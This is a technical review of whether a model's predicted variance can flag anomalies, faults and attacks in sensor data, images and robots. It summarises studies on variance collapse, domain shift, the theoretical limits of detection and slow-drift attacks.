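Glow's NLL is 1.07 bits lower on the house numbers than on the CIFAR-10 photographs, or 0.745 in natural logarithms. With the same difference in NLL, a forecasting model that predicts each colour value from earlier ones and has the right variance on CIFAR-10 would have a lower average log-variance on the house numbers. On the photographs, its normalised residual averages 1, so its average log-variance is 2L − 1. On the house numbers, its average log-variance is at most 2L. Since L is 0.745 lower there, the average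 log-variance must be lower by at least 2 × 0.745 − 1 = 0.49. An alarm for high log-variance would then go off more readily on the familiar photographs. PixelCNN makes this kind of forecast and also assigned higher likelihood to the house numbers, but it outputs a probability for every possible pixel value, so the calculation does not apply to it exactly.

The inequality holds in only one direction. A simple image can also have a high NLL, for instance if the model predicts the wrong brightness with a low log-variance. The normalised residual is then large, and a detector that uses it will find the anomaly.

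The kind of disturbance matters too. In *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024) trained Glow on clean photographs and tested it on photographs with added noise, blur, weather effects and changes of colour or contrast. The likelihood was very sensitive to noise, but blurred and colour-shifted images received high likelihoods. Averaged over the disturbances, the AUROC was 0.58 on CIFAR-10 and 0.36 on ImageNet200, where fewer of the disturbances were noise. This fits the gyroscope experiment, in which added noise and vibration raised the log-variance. A fault that smooths the readings, such as a partly blocked pressure line, might lower it.

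A detector can also flag unusually high likelihoods. Viviers and colleagues measured how far an image's log-likelihood was from the normal average in either direction, and added the same measure for the size of its gradient. This raised Glow's average AUROC to 0.69 on CIFAR-10 and 0.65 on ImageNet200. An engineer could flag unusually low log-variances in the same way, but the alarm might then go off whenever a machine is idle.

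### Autoencoders that copy their input

Some of the failures in the literature come from the choice of likelihood. In *Bayesian Autoencoders*, Yong, Pearce and Brintrup (2020) trained autoencoders on the clothing pictures and tested them on the digits. An ordinary autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.23 with a Bernoulli likelihood, which is meant for pixels that are either black or white, and 0.98 with a Gaussian likelihood. The digits have large black backgrounds, and the Bernoulli likelihood gives a perfectly reconstructed black or white pixel a better score than a perfectly reconstructed grey one.

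The Gaussian likelihood did not help with CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The table shows results for an ensemble of five autoencoders with the variance fixed at 1, so the NLL depends only on the squared residual. Disagreement is the variance of the five reconstructions.

| Training images | Foreign images | AUROC, NLL | AUROC, disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.976 | 0.995 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.999 | 0.996 |
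| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.969 | 0.931 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.039 | 0.151 |

Yong and colleagues found that the autoencoders trained on photographs reconstructed the house numbers closely. They suggest that these networks had learned to copy their input without learning what the training images have in common. Compressing each image from 3,072 values to 100 did not prevent copying, and neither did sparsity or other regularisation.

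The AUROC of 0.039 seems to result from both copying and the simplicity of the foreign images. A network that copied every image equally well would have an AUROC near 0.5. A value close to zero means that the foreign images nearly always had smaller errors than the familiar ones, probably because house numbers contain less detail.

The experiment fixed the variance, so it could not show how a variance head would behave. But even a perfect variance head would give the house numbers a low variance, because it predicts the size of the reconstruction error, and that error is small on these images even though they are anomalies.

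Disagreement failed for a similar reason. When five networks all copy an image well, their reconstructions are nearly the same, even if the training data contained nothing like that image. An operator who does not know what the next anomaly will look like cannot know whether to reverse the sign of the score. Reversing it would raise the AUROC of 0.151 to 0.849, but would lower the AUROC of 0.931 to 0.069 for the networks trained on house numbers.

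A forecasting model cannot copy the value it is predicting, but it can learn to repeat the previous reading with small adjustments. This works well for quantities that change slowly, such as a tank level or a temperature. An intruder who raises the tank level a little at a time then causes only small residuals, which give the model no basis for predicting a higher variance.

### Variances that shrink towards zero

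Variational autoencoders are prone to the collapse in predicted variance described earlier. *Addressing Variance Shrinkage in Variational Autoencoders using Quantile Regression* (Akrami, Aydore and colleagues, 2020) describes the problem for the decoder's variance. If the residual is zero, the Gaussian NLL is ½ log σ², which falls by 2.3 each time σ shrinks tenfold. The likelihood therefore has no upper limit, and the network can keep improving its training score without learning anything more about the data.

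Simple, regular data make the variance collapse worse. Akrami and colleagues give the example of speech models trained on smooth frequency curves. The network quickly learns to reconstruct the curves, its errors become small, and the variance almost vanishes. Slow and smooth sensor readings could have the same effect. The usual remedy is to fix the variance at a constant. This stops the collapse, but every input then has the same log-variance, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

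The team's alternative is quantile regression. The network predicts two quantiles for each pixel: the median and the value below which 15% of observations should fall. For the lower quantile, the loss charges 0.15 for each unit by which the observation lies above the prediction and 0.85 for each unit by which it lies below. Raising the prediction slightly saves 0.15 whenever the observation is above it and costs 0.85 whenever it is below. The savings and costs balance when exactly 15% of observations are below. In a Gaussian distribution, this quantile lies 1.036 standard deviations under the median, so

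σ = (median − lower quantile) / 1.036

Akrami and colleagues trained both designs on brain scans with sparse lesions from people with head injuries, then tested them on scans from stroke patients in which experts had outlined the lesions. They divided each pixel's residual by the predicted standard deviation, smoothed the result and measured how well it separated lesion pixels from the rest. The AUROC over 15 patients was 0.56 for the ordinary variational autoencoder and 0.94 for the quantile version.

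*Deep Quantile Regression for Uncertainty Estimation in Unsupervised and Supervised Lesion Detection* (Akrami, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) reports an extended study with 28 patients, in which the ordinary design had an AUROC of 0.52 and the quantile version had 0.92. The Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between the flagged pixels and the outlined lesions from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match), was 0.006 for the ordinary design and 0.37 for the quantile version. The quantile version's score rose to 0.41 after the team adjusted the quantiles on scans kept out of training.

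The ordinary design failed because it predicted variances so small that ordinary errors looked enormous, and the detector marked most of the brain as abnormal. This collapse in variance can make the log-variance too low to signal an anomaly and the normalised residual so high that it flags almost everything.

Quantile regression reduces the problem but does not rule it out. Akrami and colleagues argue that the variance cannot shrink because the loss contains no term that links the two quantiles. But a network that had memorised its training data could predict the observed value for both quantiles, which would make both the loss and the predicted variance zero. Quantile regression does remove the unlimited reward for shrinking the variance further, because its loss cannot fall below zero. The adjustment on separate scans is a better protection, since the network cannot have memorised them.

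An ordinary design can also avoid the collapse. Dividing by the variance worked well in the chest X-ray autoencoder of Mao and colleagues, probably because its 16-number code was too small to reproduce even the training images perfectly. The brain-scan experiments also used the variance only as a divisor, so they do not show whether the width between the quantiles would rise at a lesion. Their good results suggest that the width did not rise as much as the error.

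### Higher variance on familiar data

In *Stochastic Embeddings* (2025), Nguyen, Aldea and colleagues found a variance that was higher on familiar data than on unfamiliar data, the reverse of what a warning signal needs. Instead of using a variance head, they perturbed the network at random and measured how much its embedding of an input (the list of numbers that represents the input internally) varied. They explain the effect with high-dimensional geometry and use it to improve the detection of unfamiliar inputs.

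Dropout, a common random perturbation that switches off some of a network's units, could produce this order. Suppose it sets a feature h to zero half the time and doubles it otherwise. The standard deviation of the result is h, so a feature half as strong varies half as much. Kang and colleagues found that features often weaken on unfamiliar inputs, so such inputs would have a lower variance under dropout.

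But this mechanism cannot be the full explanation. If the features only became weaker, rescaling every embedding to the same length would remove the difference. Nguyen, Aldea and colleagues found that this rescaling, which places the embeddings on a sphere, separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs better. The directions of the embeddings must therefore also differ between the two kinds of input.

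Whether the method works can depend on how the spread is measured. Nguyen, Lu and colleagues (2022) show in *Out of Distribution Data Detection Using Dropout Bayesian Neural Networks* that earlier attempts to use the spread of embeddings under dropout can fail because of their distance measure. With a different measure, the spread improved detection of unfamiliar images, texts and malware.

Some networks output a variance for the embedding directly, which is closer to a variance head. *Unveiling the Potential of Probabilistic Embeddings in Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) describes networks of this type trained on CIFAR-10. Their variance often separated CIFAR-10 very well from textures, scenes and other photographs, and in some cases it matched or beat detectors that used class labels. But this was the variance of an internal representation, and there is no observed value to compare that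 representation with. Neither this result nor the reversed order in the perturbation study establishes how the variance of a predicted sensor reading will behave.

### Inputs that look normal

A trained network without memory or random draws always gives the same output for the same input. If an intruder feeds it a recorded window of normal readings, it outputs the same log-variance as it would for the original readings, whatever is happening in the plant. Some of the HAI attacks replay sensor values in this way, although the sensors that the intruder leaves alone may still reveal the attack. The variance can also stay low because the encoder discards the anomaly, as may happen with small lesions in chest X-rays.

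Replacing the log-variance with another score does not help if the score uses the same inputs. Let d be the total variation distance between the normal and anomalous inputs. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. At any threshold, the share of anomalies caught can exceed the share of normal inputs flagged by at most d. The best possible AUROC is therefore

½ + d − d²/2

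If the two distributions overlap by 90%, d is 0.1 and no score can have an AUROC above 0.595. This limit applies to the residual, the likelihood and the disagreement among ensemble members.

More information can expose anomalies that would otherwise look normal. A ten-minute recording played in a loop looks normal in any window of three readings, but an hour-long window contains exact repeats. Valve commands can also reveal a forged sensor reading, since a pressure that stays constant while its valve closes is suspicious even if both values are common on their own.

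### Why no score can be guaranteed to work

*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) argues that no method can guarantee better results than chance unless it assumes something about the anomalies. This applies to any score, including the log-variance. For example, if a score is chosen using only normal data, the anomalies could be normal inputs that score below the median. They would follow a different distribution from the normal data, but the score would rank them too low, with an AUROC of 0.25.

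The example is plausible. A pump stuck in its quietest state produces only readings that also occur in normal operation. If the score is the log-variance, all of these readings may score below the median. A different score might detect this fault, but it would miss some other set of anomalies in the same way.

The argument assumes that anomalies may lie among the normal inputs and that the guarantee must cover every possible distribution of anomalies. A natural objection is that real anomalies are not arbitrary. A detector needs to catch inputs chosen to have a low score only if an intruder knows how inputs are scored and can choose them.

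Zhang and colleagues themselves doubt that overlap explains the failures on images. In Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's summary of their view, the foreign images do not overlap with the training images, and the most likely cause is a poor fit of the model. If a photograph of a house number can never occur in the training distribution, a perfect model gives it a density of zero. The entropy explanation depends on the assumption that the two distributions cover the same range of images. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that a poor fit may be part of the problem, because without overlap a perfect model would give the foreign images an infinitely low average log-likelihood, which nobody has observed. Better models could solve the problem if poor fit is the main cause, but they won't be enough if the distributions overlap.

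Detection can be impossible even when normal and anomalous values do not overlap. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) gives an example in which normal values can fall anywhere between 0 and 1 except at a single point, and all anomalies fall on that point. No finite set of normal values reveals where the point is. The paper proves that if a share α of future inputs is anomalous, no learning method can guarantee an error rate below α(1 − α) for all pairs of distributions that do not overlap. With 1% anomalies, this bound is 0.99%, barely below the 1% error rate of a detector that never raises an alarm.

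Stronger assumptions lead to better results. In the table, "fixed amount" means that one can calculate how much data will be enough before collecting any. Otherwise, the method can only determine this as the data come in.

| Assumption, in addition to no overlap | Can a detector be learned from normal data? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| A known minimum distance between normal and anomalous inputs | Yes, with a fixed amount of data if the normal range has a known maximum size |
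| A known limit on how abruptly one of the two densities can change | Yes, with a fixed amount of data if the normal range has a known maximum size |
| A convex normal range, meaning that every point between two normal points is normal | No, if there are two or more variables |
| A convex normal range and a normal distribution with a density | Yes, but with no fixed amount of data |

The method for the second row accepts every new input within a distance τ of a training example and flags the rest. If anomalies are always more than τ from normal inputs, it never misses one, and its false alarms become rarer as it collects more examples. The number of examples it needs can grow exponentially with the number of sensors that vary independently.

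Garov and Chaudhuri conclude that detection may work in practice because real data have favourable properties of this kind. But their guarantees apply to detectors that measure distances or densities among the inputs. A variance head measures neither, so it can give an anomaly a low variance even when the assumptions hold. In the cell-counting experiment of Gustafsson and colleagues, the predicted variance missed the unfamiliar counts in the gap, but a density model detected them.

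The assumptions can also fail in an ordinary plant. If a boiler normally runs at either low or high pressure and passes quickly between them, its normal range is not convex. A detector based on convexity would classify a boiler stuck at a pressure halfway between the two as normal.

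## When the variance rises, is something wrong?

An attack or a fault can raise the predicted log-variance, but so can a harmless change, such as a new product on the line. It can also rise when the machine enters a state that has always been noisy, such as starting up, because the model has correctly learned to predict large errors there. An alarm for a new product or an ordinary start-up is a false alarm.

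### Noisy states that the model has learned

A variance head should predict a high variance in a noisy state. *Scalable Heteroskedastic Gaussian Process Models for Large Inhomogeneous Datasets* (2026) estimates the variance of an instrument's readings and finds it highest at high energies and low currents, where one would expect the instrument to be noisy. *Fault Detection in Solar Thermal Systems using Probabilistic Reconstructions* (2025) uses a variance head because the normal range of collector temperatures depends on the season and what the system is doing.

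Suppose a machine runs steadily 95% of the time and spends the other 5% starting up. Its predicted standard deviation is typically 0.1 in steady running and 0.5 during start-up, which gives log-variances of about −4.61 and −1.39. Assume the log-variance has a Gaussian spread around each of these values, with standard deviation 0.4. A fault in steady running raises the predicted standard deviation to 0.25, so the log-variance rises to about −2.77, with the same spread. Each threshold in the table flags 1% of the normal readings used to set it.

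| Threshold on the log-variance | Steady readings flagged | Start-up readings flagged | Fault readings caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3.67, set on steady running only | 1% | 100% | 99% |
| −1.05, set on all normal readings | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| −3.67 for steady running, −0.46 for start-up | 1% | 1% | 99% |

A single threshold set on steady running flags every start-up, while one set on all normal readings misses the fault and raises false alarms only during start-ups. The instrument study found a similar pattern when it used one constant variance to test which peaks in the signal were real. This test kept doubtful peaks where the noise was stronger than the constant implied and rejected peaks in quiet regions that a local variance would have kept.

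Separate thresholds solve the problem only if the operator knows which state the machine is in. If the program infers the state from the same sensor readings, it may mistake the fault for a start-up and miss it, because −2.77 is well below the start-up threshold of −0.46. The control system's log of start commands would be a safer source, but some states don't begin with a command. *Catching Every Ripple* (2026) gives the example of holiday shopping, which changes what counts as a normal card transaction and can hide fraud among legitimate purchases. Each state also needs enough normal readings, since a 1% threshold based on 100 start-up readings depends on the one or two highest.

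Dividing the residual by the predicted standard deviation adjusts for the state without needing a label. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (2025) raises an alarm when the residual exceeds 2.576 predicted standard deviations, which gives a 1% false-alarm rate if the errors are Gaussian. For the machine above, the threshold is a residual of 0.26 in steady running and 1.29 during start-up, so a fault during start-up has to cause an error five times as large to raise the alarm. *Wavelet-Packet-based Noise Signatures With Higher-Order Statistics for Anomaly Prediction* (2025) describes the same drawback in scores that divide by the normal variance, where an anomaly is harder to detect if it disturbs only what already varies a lot.

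### When normal operation changes

Separate thresholds also stop working if the plant enters a state that was not in the training data. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) distinguishes data drift, in which familiar behaviours become more or less frequent, from concept drift, in which the behaviours themselves change. Even data drift can cause more false alarms. If the machine starts up twice as often, the threshold of −1.05 flags 2% of normal readings instead of 1%.

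Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Anomaly Detection in the Open World*, studied such changes in security systems. They point out that a detector trained only on normal data suffers especially when normal behaviour changes. Without labels, it cannot separate a harmless change from a real anomaly. Their framework, OWAD, has four steps:

1. **Calibration.** OWAD replaces each output of the detector with the share of known normal samples that look more anomalous. This spreads out scores that would otherwise crowd together near one end of the scale.
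2. **Detection.** It compares histograms of the calibrated scores for old and new samples. To judge whether the difference could be chance, it shuffles the two sets together many times and counts how often a random split differs as much.
3. **Explanation.** It looks for a small set of new samples that, together with the old samples that are still typical, reproduces the new histogram. An analyst labels the selected new samples and removes any anomalies.
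4. **Adaptation.** It updates the detector on the remaining samples, with a penalty for changing the parameters that matter most for the old samples that are still valid.

The detectors in the study output reconstruction errors or probabilities, but the first two steps would work equally well on a log-variance. Those steps show only that the scores have changed, and the analyst has to judge whether the change is harmless.

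In a test on 214 days of supercomputer logs, the team updated a detector once, using labels for at most 30% of the new samples. Two test periods later, the updated detector raised 2,519 false alarms and missed 35 anomalies, compared with 6,585 and 39 without the update. The F-score was 0.65 instead of 0.42. These figures imply that just over half of the updated detector's alarms were still false, compared with almost three quarters without the update.

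The team also tried OWAD on logs from the control system of a Chinese power grid. The table gives the number of false alarms on three devices.

| Device | Week 1 | Week 9 | Week 18, no update | Week 18, updated in week 9 | Cause of the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 25 | 79 | No shift detected | None |
| B | 45 | 1,027 | 1,678 | 154 | Change in the number of users and in file transfers |
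| C | 68 | 3,071 | 3,103 | 98 | System update that changed the order of services after a reboot |

An ordinary system update thus multiplied the false alarms on device C by 45. For one device, OWAD selected about 200 log entries, and an operator needed half an hour to label and explain them. The team had no confirmed attacks in these logs and counted only false alarms, so it is unknown whether the updated detectors would have missed more attacks.

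Later systems try to work without the analyst. In *Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection*, Mousavipour, Dimanchev and Ghaderi (2025) object that OWAD can adapt only with clean normal data, which is hard to obtain. Their system learns from labelled attacks at the start and then labels new traffic itself. They report F1 scores up to 11.72% higher than OWAD's. But in one of their two experiments, 98% of the normal records from the later period were synthetic, because the original recording was almost all attacks.

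Automatic adaptation can also teach the model that an attack or a fault is normal. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025) keeps a set of normal patterns that it can add to, switch off and switch back on, and it uses the local frequency of an unseen pattern to tell a genuine change from an anomaly. That is reasonable for brief anomalies, but an attack that lasts 48 minutes, like the longest in the recordings that Hammami and colleagues used, could repeat its pattern many times and be mistaken for a genuine change.

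In *Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams*, Wojak-Strzelecka, Bobek and colleagues (2026) leave the operator to decide whether a change is a failure or a domain shift. They worked with simulated data from a steel-rolling mill, where a new product can look like a failure because it needs different settings. Their program marks when the change occurs, retrains the anomaly detector on a few labelled readings, and plots how much each sensor contributes to the detector's decisions before and after. In their example of a worn bearing, the contribution of one electric current, which an expert had named as important, fell below zero when the failure began. This is only one example. The detector also adapts while the operator is still deciding, so it may have adapted to a failure by the time the operator decides.

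### Normal and anomalous data from a new domain

A detector can fail even if it correctly gives a high score to everything unfamiliar. Jacob and Diao (2025), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series across Heterogeneous Domains*, studied repeated runs of programs that process streams of data on a cluster of computers. A domain here is a combination of settings, such as the memory limit, and the rate at which data arrive. A model trained on N normal runs learns roughly the average of their distributions:

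p_train(x | normal) = (1/N) Σ p(x | normal, dᵢ)

where dᵢ is the domain of run i. The number of possible domains is unlimited, so later runs will mostly come from domains that are missing from this average. Their normal readings can then be improbable under the model, and so can their anomalies, and nothing in the training determines which will be more improbable.

An anomalous reading may even look more familiar than a normal reading from a new domain. When a burst of input hits one of these programs, its processing delay rises compared with the rest of the run, but a delay of that length is ordinary in runs with other settings.

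Jacob and Diao tested 13 existing methods, and the best reached a peak F1 score of 0.66. The methods that modelled the training data most precisely scored it very uniformly, but they were also the most sensitive to a change of domain and scored normal test data much like anomalies. A variance head would have the same problem, because a variance that rose reliably on every unfamiliar input would also rise on every normal run in a new domain.

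Their own method, DIVAD, splits each input into two codes. One has to carry the information that identifies the domain, and the other is meant to contain only what stays the same across domains. The anomaly score is the negative log-likelihood of the second code. Two versions reached peak F1 scores of 0.79 and 0.76. These are the best results over all the model settings tried, each at its best threshold, so an operator without labelled anomalies should expect lower scores.

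On a second dataset, the team tested on each of 12 servers in turn after training on the other 11. DIVAD's best result beat the strongest earlier method's on 11 of the 12 servers, but its median result was better on only 7, so the gain depends on careful tuning. The method also assumes that anomalies affect something that is constant across domains. Memory use differs between domains, for example, so DIVAD might discard evidence of a fault that shows only in memory use.

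### Flagging unusually low values too

A change in conditions can also make a model unusually confident, as when the predicted variance dropped for tissue slides from another institution. Cotti, Cominelli and colleagues (2026), in *From Activity Recognition to Shift Detection*, built a score that covers both unusually high and unusually low confidence. Their network recognises twelve activities, such as walking, sitting and clapping, from how a moving body disturbs Wi-Fi signals. They trained it on one person in one room, with the receiver in one position.

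The best version uses evidential uncertainty, which is not a predicted log-variance. The network outputs an amount of evidence for each activity, and the uncertainty is u = K / (K + total evidence), where K is the number of activities. The uncertainty is 1 when there is no evidence and falls towards 0 as evidence increases.

Some activities normally produce more uncertainty than others, so the score compares u only with the training samples that the network assigned to the same activity k:

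A(u, k) = −log max( 2 · min(F_k(u), 1 − F_k(u)), 1/(n_k + 1) )

Here F_k(u) is the share of those n_k samples with an uncertainty below u, with ties counting half. The median has F = 0.5 and scores 0. Values at the 1st and 99th percentiles both score 3.9. The second term inside the maximum avoids taking the logarithm of zero. To set the threshold, the team kept a fifth of the training samples out of the comparison and chose the level that about 5% of these held-out samples would exceed.

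The score was tested on eleven datasets that had not been used for training or for setting the threshold. Each had a new receiver position, person, recording session or room.

| Source of the uncertainty | Mean AUROC | Shifted samples flagged | Familiar samples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for each activity | 0.897 | 82.5% | 5.2% |
| Evidence, trained with an adversarial network | 0.821 | 65.1% | 3.9% |
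| Spread of ordinary class probabilities | 0.662 | 22.5% | 5.6% |

Results varied widely around the averages. The best version detected a new person with an AUROC of 0.97 at two receiver positions but 0.69 at the third, and a move to an office with AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.97. Cotti and colleagues conclude that the same physical change does not always affect the uncertainty in the same way, and that the score does not reveal which change occurred. They report no one-sided version, so it is unclear how much the lower tail contributed.

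A false-positive rate of 5.2% is also high for continuous use. The network takes three-second windows that start a third of a second apart, so scoring every window would give about nine false alarms a minute, though many would cluster because the windows overlap.

All eleven shifts were harmless. Flagging them is useful here because the activity labels may be wrong in a new room, but a security team would count each detection as a false alarm.

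An engineer could use the same formula with log σ² in place of u and the operating state in place of the activity. If the control system reports a start-up but the log-variance stays at −4.61, the motor may not be turning. A threshold for high values alone would miss this. Comparing values within each state also avoids an alarm every time the machine idles, if idling is a known state.

### Finding the cause of a rise

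A rise alone is weak evidence of an attack if harmless changes are more common than attacks. Suppose that in 1,000 hours of operation, a system is under attack for one hour and in some harmless new condition for 20. An alarm on the log-variance goes off in 80% of the hours of either kind and in 1% of the remaining hours. Only 3% of the alarms then come from attacks, and 60% come from harmless changes. Even if the alarm went off in every hour of either kind, only 3% of alarms would come from attacks.

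High uncertainty can even be a sign that an alarm is false. *Enhancing Disruption Prediction through Bayesian Neural Network in KSTAR* (2023) trained a network to predict disruptions, which are sudden losses of the hot plasma in a fusion device. Most of the network's false alarms and missed disruptions had high aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, while its correct alarms did not. Unlike a detector trained only on normal data, this network learned from examples of disruptions, so its uncertainty was about whether a disruption was coming.

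The operator therefore needs a second measurement. The table sets out what one would expect from several candidates, based on the evidence so far.

| Cause of the rise | Log-variance compared with the same state | Disagreement among models | Normalised residual | Records from outside the sensor data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy state the model has learned | Normal | Usually low | Normal | A start command |
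| Harmless new condition | High | Often high | Varies | A new product or a software update |
| Fault or attack | High | Often high | Varies | No planned change |

Comparing against the same state and checking whether models disagree can both identify a noisy state that the model has learned, but neither can distinguish a harmless new condition from an attack, because both are unfamiliar to the model. The residual can't reliably distinguish them either, because it can be large after a harmless change and look normal during an attack if the variance has risen with the error.

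A longer stretch of history may help. *MORA* (Mou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the same short window twice, once from that window alone and once with a longer history. If the history reduces the error, the method subtracts part of the reduction from the anomaly score, so the history can lower a score but never raise it. The method had the best average rank on four datasets, but the history itself added little on two of them. It raised the best F1 score from 67.2% to 70.0% on server data and made almost no difference on the stream-processing runs that Jacob and Diao also used. On the server data, the long window worked best at 320 readings. At one reading per second, a window that long would contain only attack readings about five minutes into an attack.

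The pattern of scores over time is another clue. In simulated data, *TimeLAVA* (2026) found that isolated spikes gave a few extreme scores, while a lasting change gave two clusters, one before the change and one after. This difference can separate a garbled reading from a new operating state, but a long attack would probably also produce two clusters.

Records from outside the sensor data, such as production schedules, maintenance logs, operator commands and measurements from an independent instrument, are the most direct evidence of why the variance rose. *Hybrid Machine Learning Modeling of Engineering Systems* (2022) gives the example of a pipeline in which a pressure reading drifts. If engineers know from another source that the flow has not changed, they can suspect the pressure sensor.

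In the example of 1,000 hours, suppose that such records account for nine in ten of the harmless changes and never cause an attack to be dismissed. The share of alarms that come from attacks rises from 3% to about 7%. If separate thresholds for each state also cut false alarms from other causes to a tenth, the share reaches 24%. An intruder who can forge sensor readings may also be able to forge a maintenance entry, so the records should come from a system that the intruder cannot reach through the plant's network.

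## Can the variance rise before the error does?

In an abrupt attack, a forecasting model's log-variance cannot rise before the residual does, because the model's input still contains only normal readings. It could rise first when a change builds up slowly, but apparently no study has measured how often this happens.

An "early" warning can mean one that comes before the residual crosses its alarm threshold, before the model's accuracy falls, or before anyone or anything is harmed. These events can be far apart. Accuracy is an average over many predictions, so it may fall well after the first large residual. Harm may follow hours later, or in less than a second if the machine is a robot losing its balance.

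In all three senses, a warning may use only the readings available at the time. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026), which studies sudden changes in a system's state, defines an early-warning predictor as a causal function, meaning one that uses no later data, that predicts whether the change will happen within a fixed time from now.

A forecasting model can predict log-variance from past readings alone, but Hammami and colleagues set their alarm threshold from a window of scores centred on the current point, so about half of the scores come later. If the window covered 61 readings at one per second, an operator would wait 30 seconds for each decision. A live detector would have to use only past scores, and its alarms could differ from the published ones.

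### An abrupt attack and a window of three

Suppose a forecasting model predicts each reading from the previous three, and an attack changes the readings abruptly at step t.

| Step | Attacked readings in the window | Residual | Log-variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| t − 1 | 0 of 3 | Normal | Normal |
| t | 0 of 3 | Can jump | Normal |
| t + 1 | 1 of 3 | Can stay high | Can start to rise |
| t + 2 | 2 of 3 | Can stay high | Can rise further |
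| t + 3 | 3 of 3 | May shrink again | Can stay high |

If an attack begins at step t, the residual for that step can respond immediately because it compares an attacked reading with a forecast from normal ones. The attack can first affect the log-variance for step t + 1. A program can compute both values as soon as reading t arrives, so the variance can rise no earlier than the error. If the program waits until step t + 1 to evaluate that step's variance, the variance signal comes one step after the error.

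Using a longer window or forecasting further ahead does not help, because a forecast made before step t does not reflect the attack unless something unusual has already appeared in the readings.

Later in the attack, the log-variance may be a better signal than the residual. By step t + 3, the window contains only attacked readings, and a model that has learned to repeat recent values may predict the next forged value well. The residual would then shrink although the attack continues, while the log-variance may stay high because the window is unfamiliar. The log-variance would then be useful for recognising an attack in progress, but not for early warning.

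In a reconstruction model, both signals can respond at step t, so they tie again.

### Precursors and slow changes

The variance can rise before the error does in two situations. A precursor, an unusual pattern that comes before the anomaly, may enter the window, or the inputs may drift away from the training data while the forecasts remain accurate.

*MultiRC* (2024) calls the period in which precursors appear the reaction time, and treats anomalies without one as unpredictable. A worn bearing may vibrate slightly for days before it fails. A script starts the attacks in the HAI recordings, so there is no obvious reason for a precursor. However, an abrupt command can have a gradual effect. If the script forges a set point that the model does not monitor, the model's inputs may show only a gradual change in water level.

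Precursors are also hard to learn. Zhao et al. (2024), in *Unsupervised Time Series Anomaly Prediction with Importance-based Generative Contrastive Learning*, note that most methods rely on hand-labelled precursors, which few operators have. A forecasting model trained on normal data may not respond to precursors. *RED-F* (2025) criticises two earlier forecasting methods because the normal pattern dominates their predictions even when a precursor is present.

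*EVOLVE* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses variance to predict anomalies. Its model takes in 96 readings, generates several possible futures and uses the variance among them as the risk score for each future step. This variance is closer to disagreement among models than to the output of a variance head. In one plotted example from a server, the score rises sharply at about step 40, and the anomaly begins at about step 45.

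The average results are much weaker than this example. On VUS-ROC, a relative of AUROC that tolerates small timing errors, the model scored between 42 and 72 out of 100 on six datasets, and 58 on the server data that the example came from. It still beat all 13 methods that the team compared it with, so predicting anomalies from normal-looking history is evidently hard. Its variance also had an advantage over that of an ordinary variance head, because the training loss pushed it down on normal windows and up on windows into which the team had injected artificial anomalies.

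During a slow drift, the predicted variance could rise before the error does, even without a precursor. Suppose a sensor normally stays between 0.40 and 0.60, and a model forecasts each reading by repeating the last one, with a typical error of 0.01. An intruder then raises the reading by 0.002 per second, starting from 0.50. This adds only 0.002 to each residual, a tenth of the margin of two standard deviations. After 50 seconds the reading leaves its normal range, and a variance head might then predict a higher variance.

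That warning has limited value because a fixed upper limit of 0.60 on the sensor would catch the drift at the same moment without a neural network. The variance head would help only if each sensor stayed within its limits while the combination of readings became unusual, but in the image experiments described earlier, the predicted variance did not rise for values in a gap between familiar ones. The rising variance would also delay the alarm in a detector that relies on interval violations.

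Some faults even reduce the prediction error. *ACTUS How Uncertain Is My Action?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies robots whose motors do not carry out commands exactly. A weakened motor moves the arm less than commanded, and smaller movements can be easier to predict, so the normalised residual may fall. The variance in their method depends on the command, which the fault does not change, so it would not reveal the fault either. They detect such faults from the direction of the residual. Across 254 changes to the motors' behaviour, using the residual's direction instead of its size raised the AUROC by up to 0.38.

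### Slow drift in four simulated robots

In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) measured how fast a drift must be for prediction errors to reveal it. Hong monitored the size of these errors and their observed variance over time. The models predicted only a mean, so the study did not test a predicted variance.

Hong trained four simulated robots to move and gave each a world model, a network that predicts the next sensor readings from the current readings and the robot's action. Each test run lasted up to 1,000 steps. After 300 normal steps, Hong began to distort the velocity readings in one of two ways:

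- **Linear drift:** the distortion after t steps is ε·t, so it keeps growing.
- **Periodic drift:** the distortion is ε·sin(2π·0.01·t), so it swings between −ε and ε every 100 steps.

The 16 values of ε ranged from 0.0001 to 0.5, with 80 runs for each combination of settings. Three kinds of detector monitored the squared prediction error. The first compared a moving average of the error with its normal level, the second computed the variance of the last 50 errors, and the third compared individual errors with a high percentile of the normal errors.

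With linear drift, every detector had a sharp threshold drift rate. Each detector almost never raised an alarm below its threshold and almost always raised one a little above it. The table gives the range of thresholds for different settings of the moving-average detector.

| Robot | Mean squared error without drift | Drift per step needed for detection | Did it fall before detection? |
|---|---|---|---|
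| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | 0.163 | 0.0003–0.004 | No |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 0.095 | 0.0003–0.003 | Somewhat |
| Ant (four legs) | 0.025 | 0.0001–0.001 | No |
| Hopper (one leg) | 0.002 | 0.007–0.012 | Yes |

Hopper had the most accurate world model but needed the fastest drift for detection, so a low prediction error does not guarantee a sensitive monitor. Larger world models did not help. HalfCheetah's error fell from 0.254 with the smallest network to 0.145 with the largest, but the threshold did not change. Hong attributes this to the detector dividing the error by its normal spread, which shrinks along with the error.

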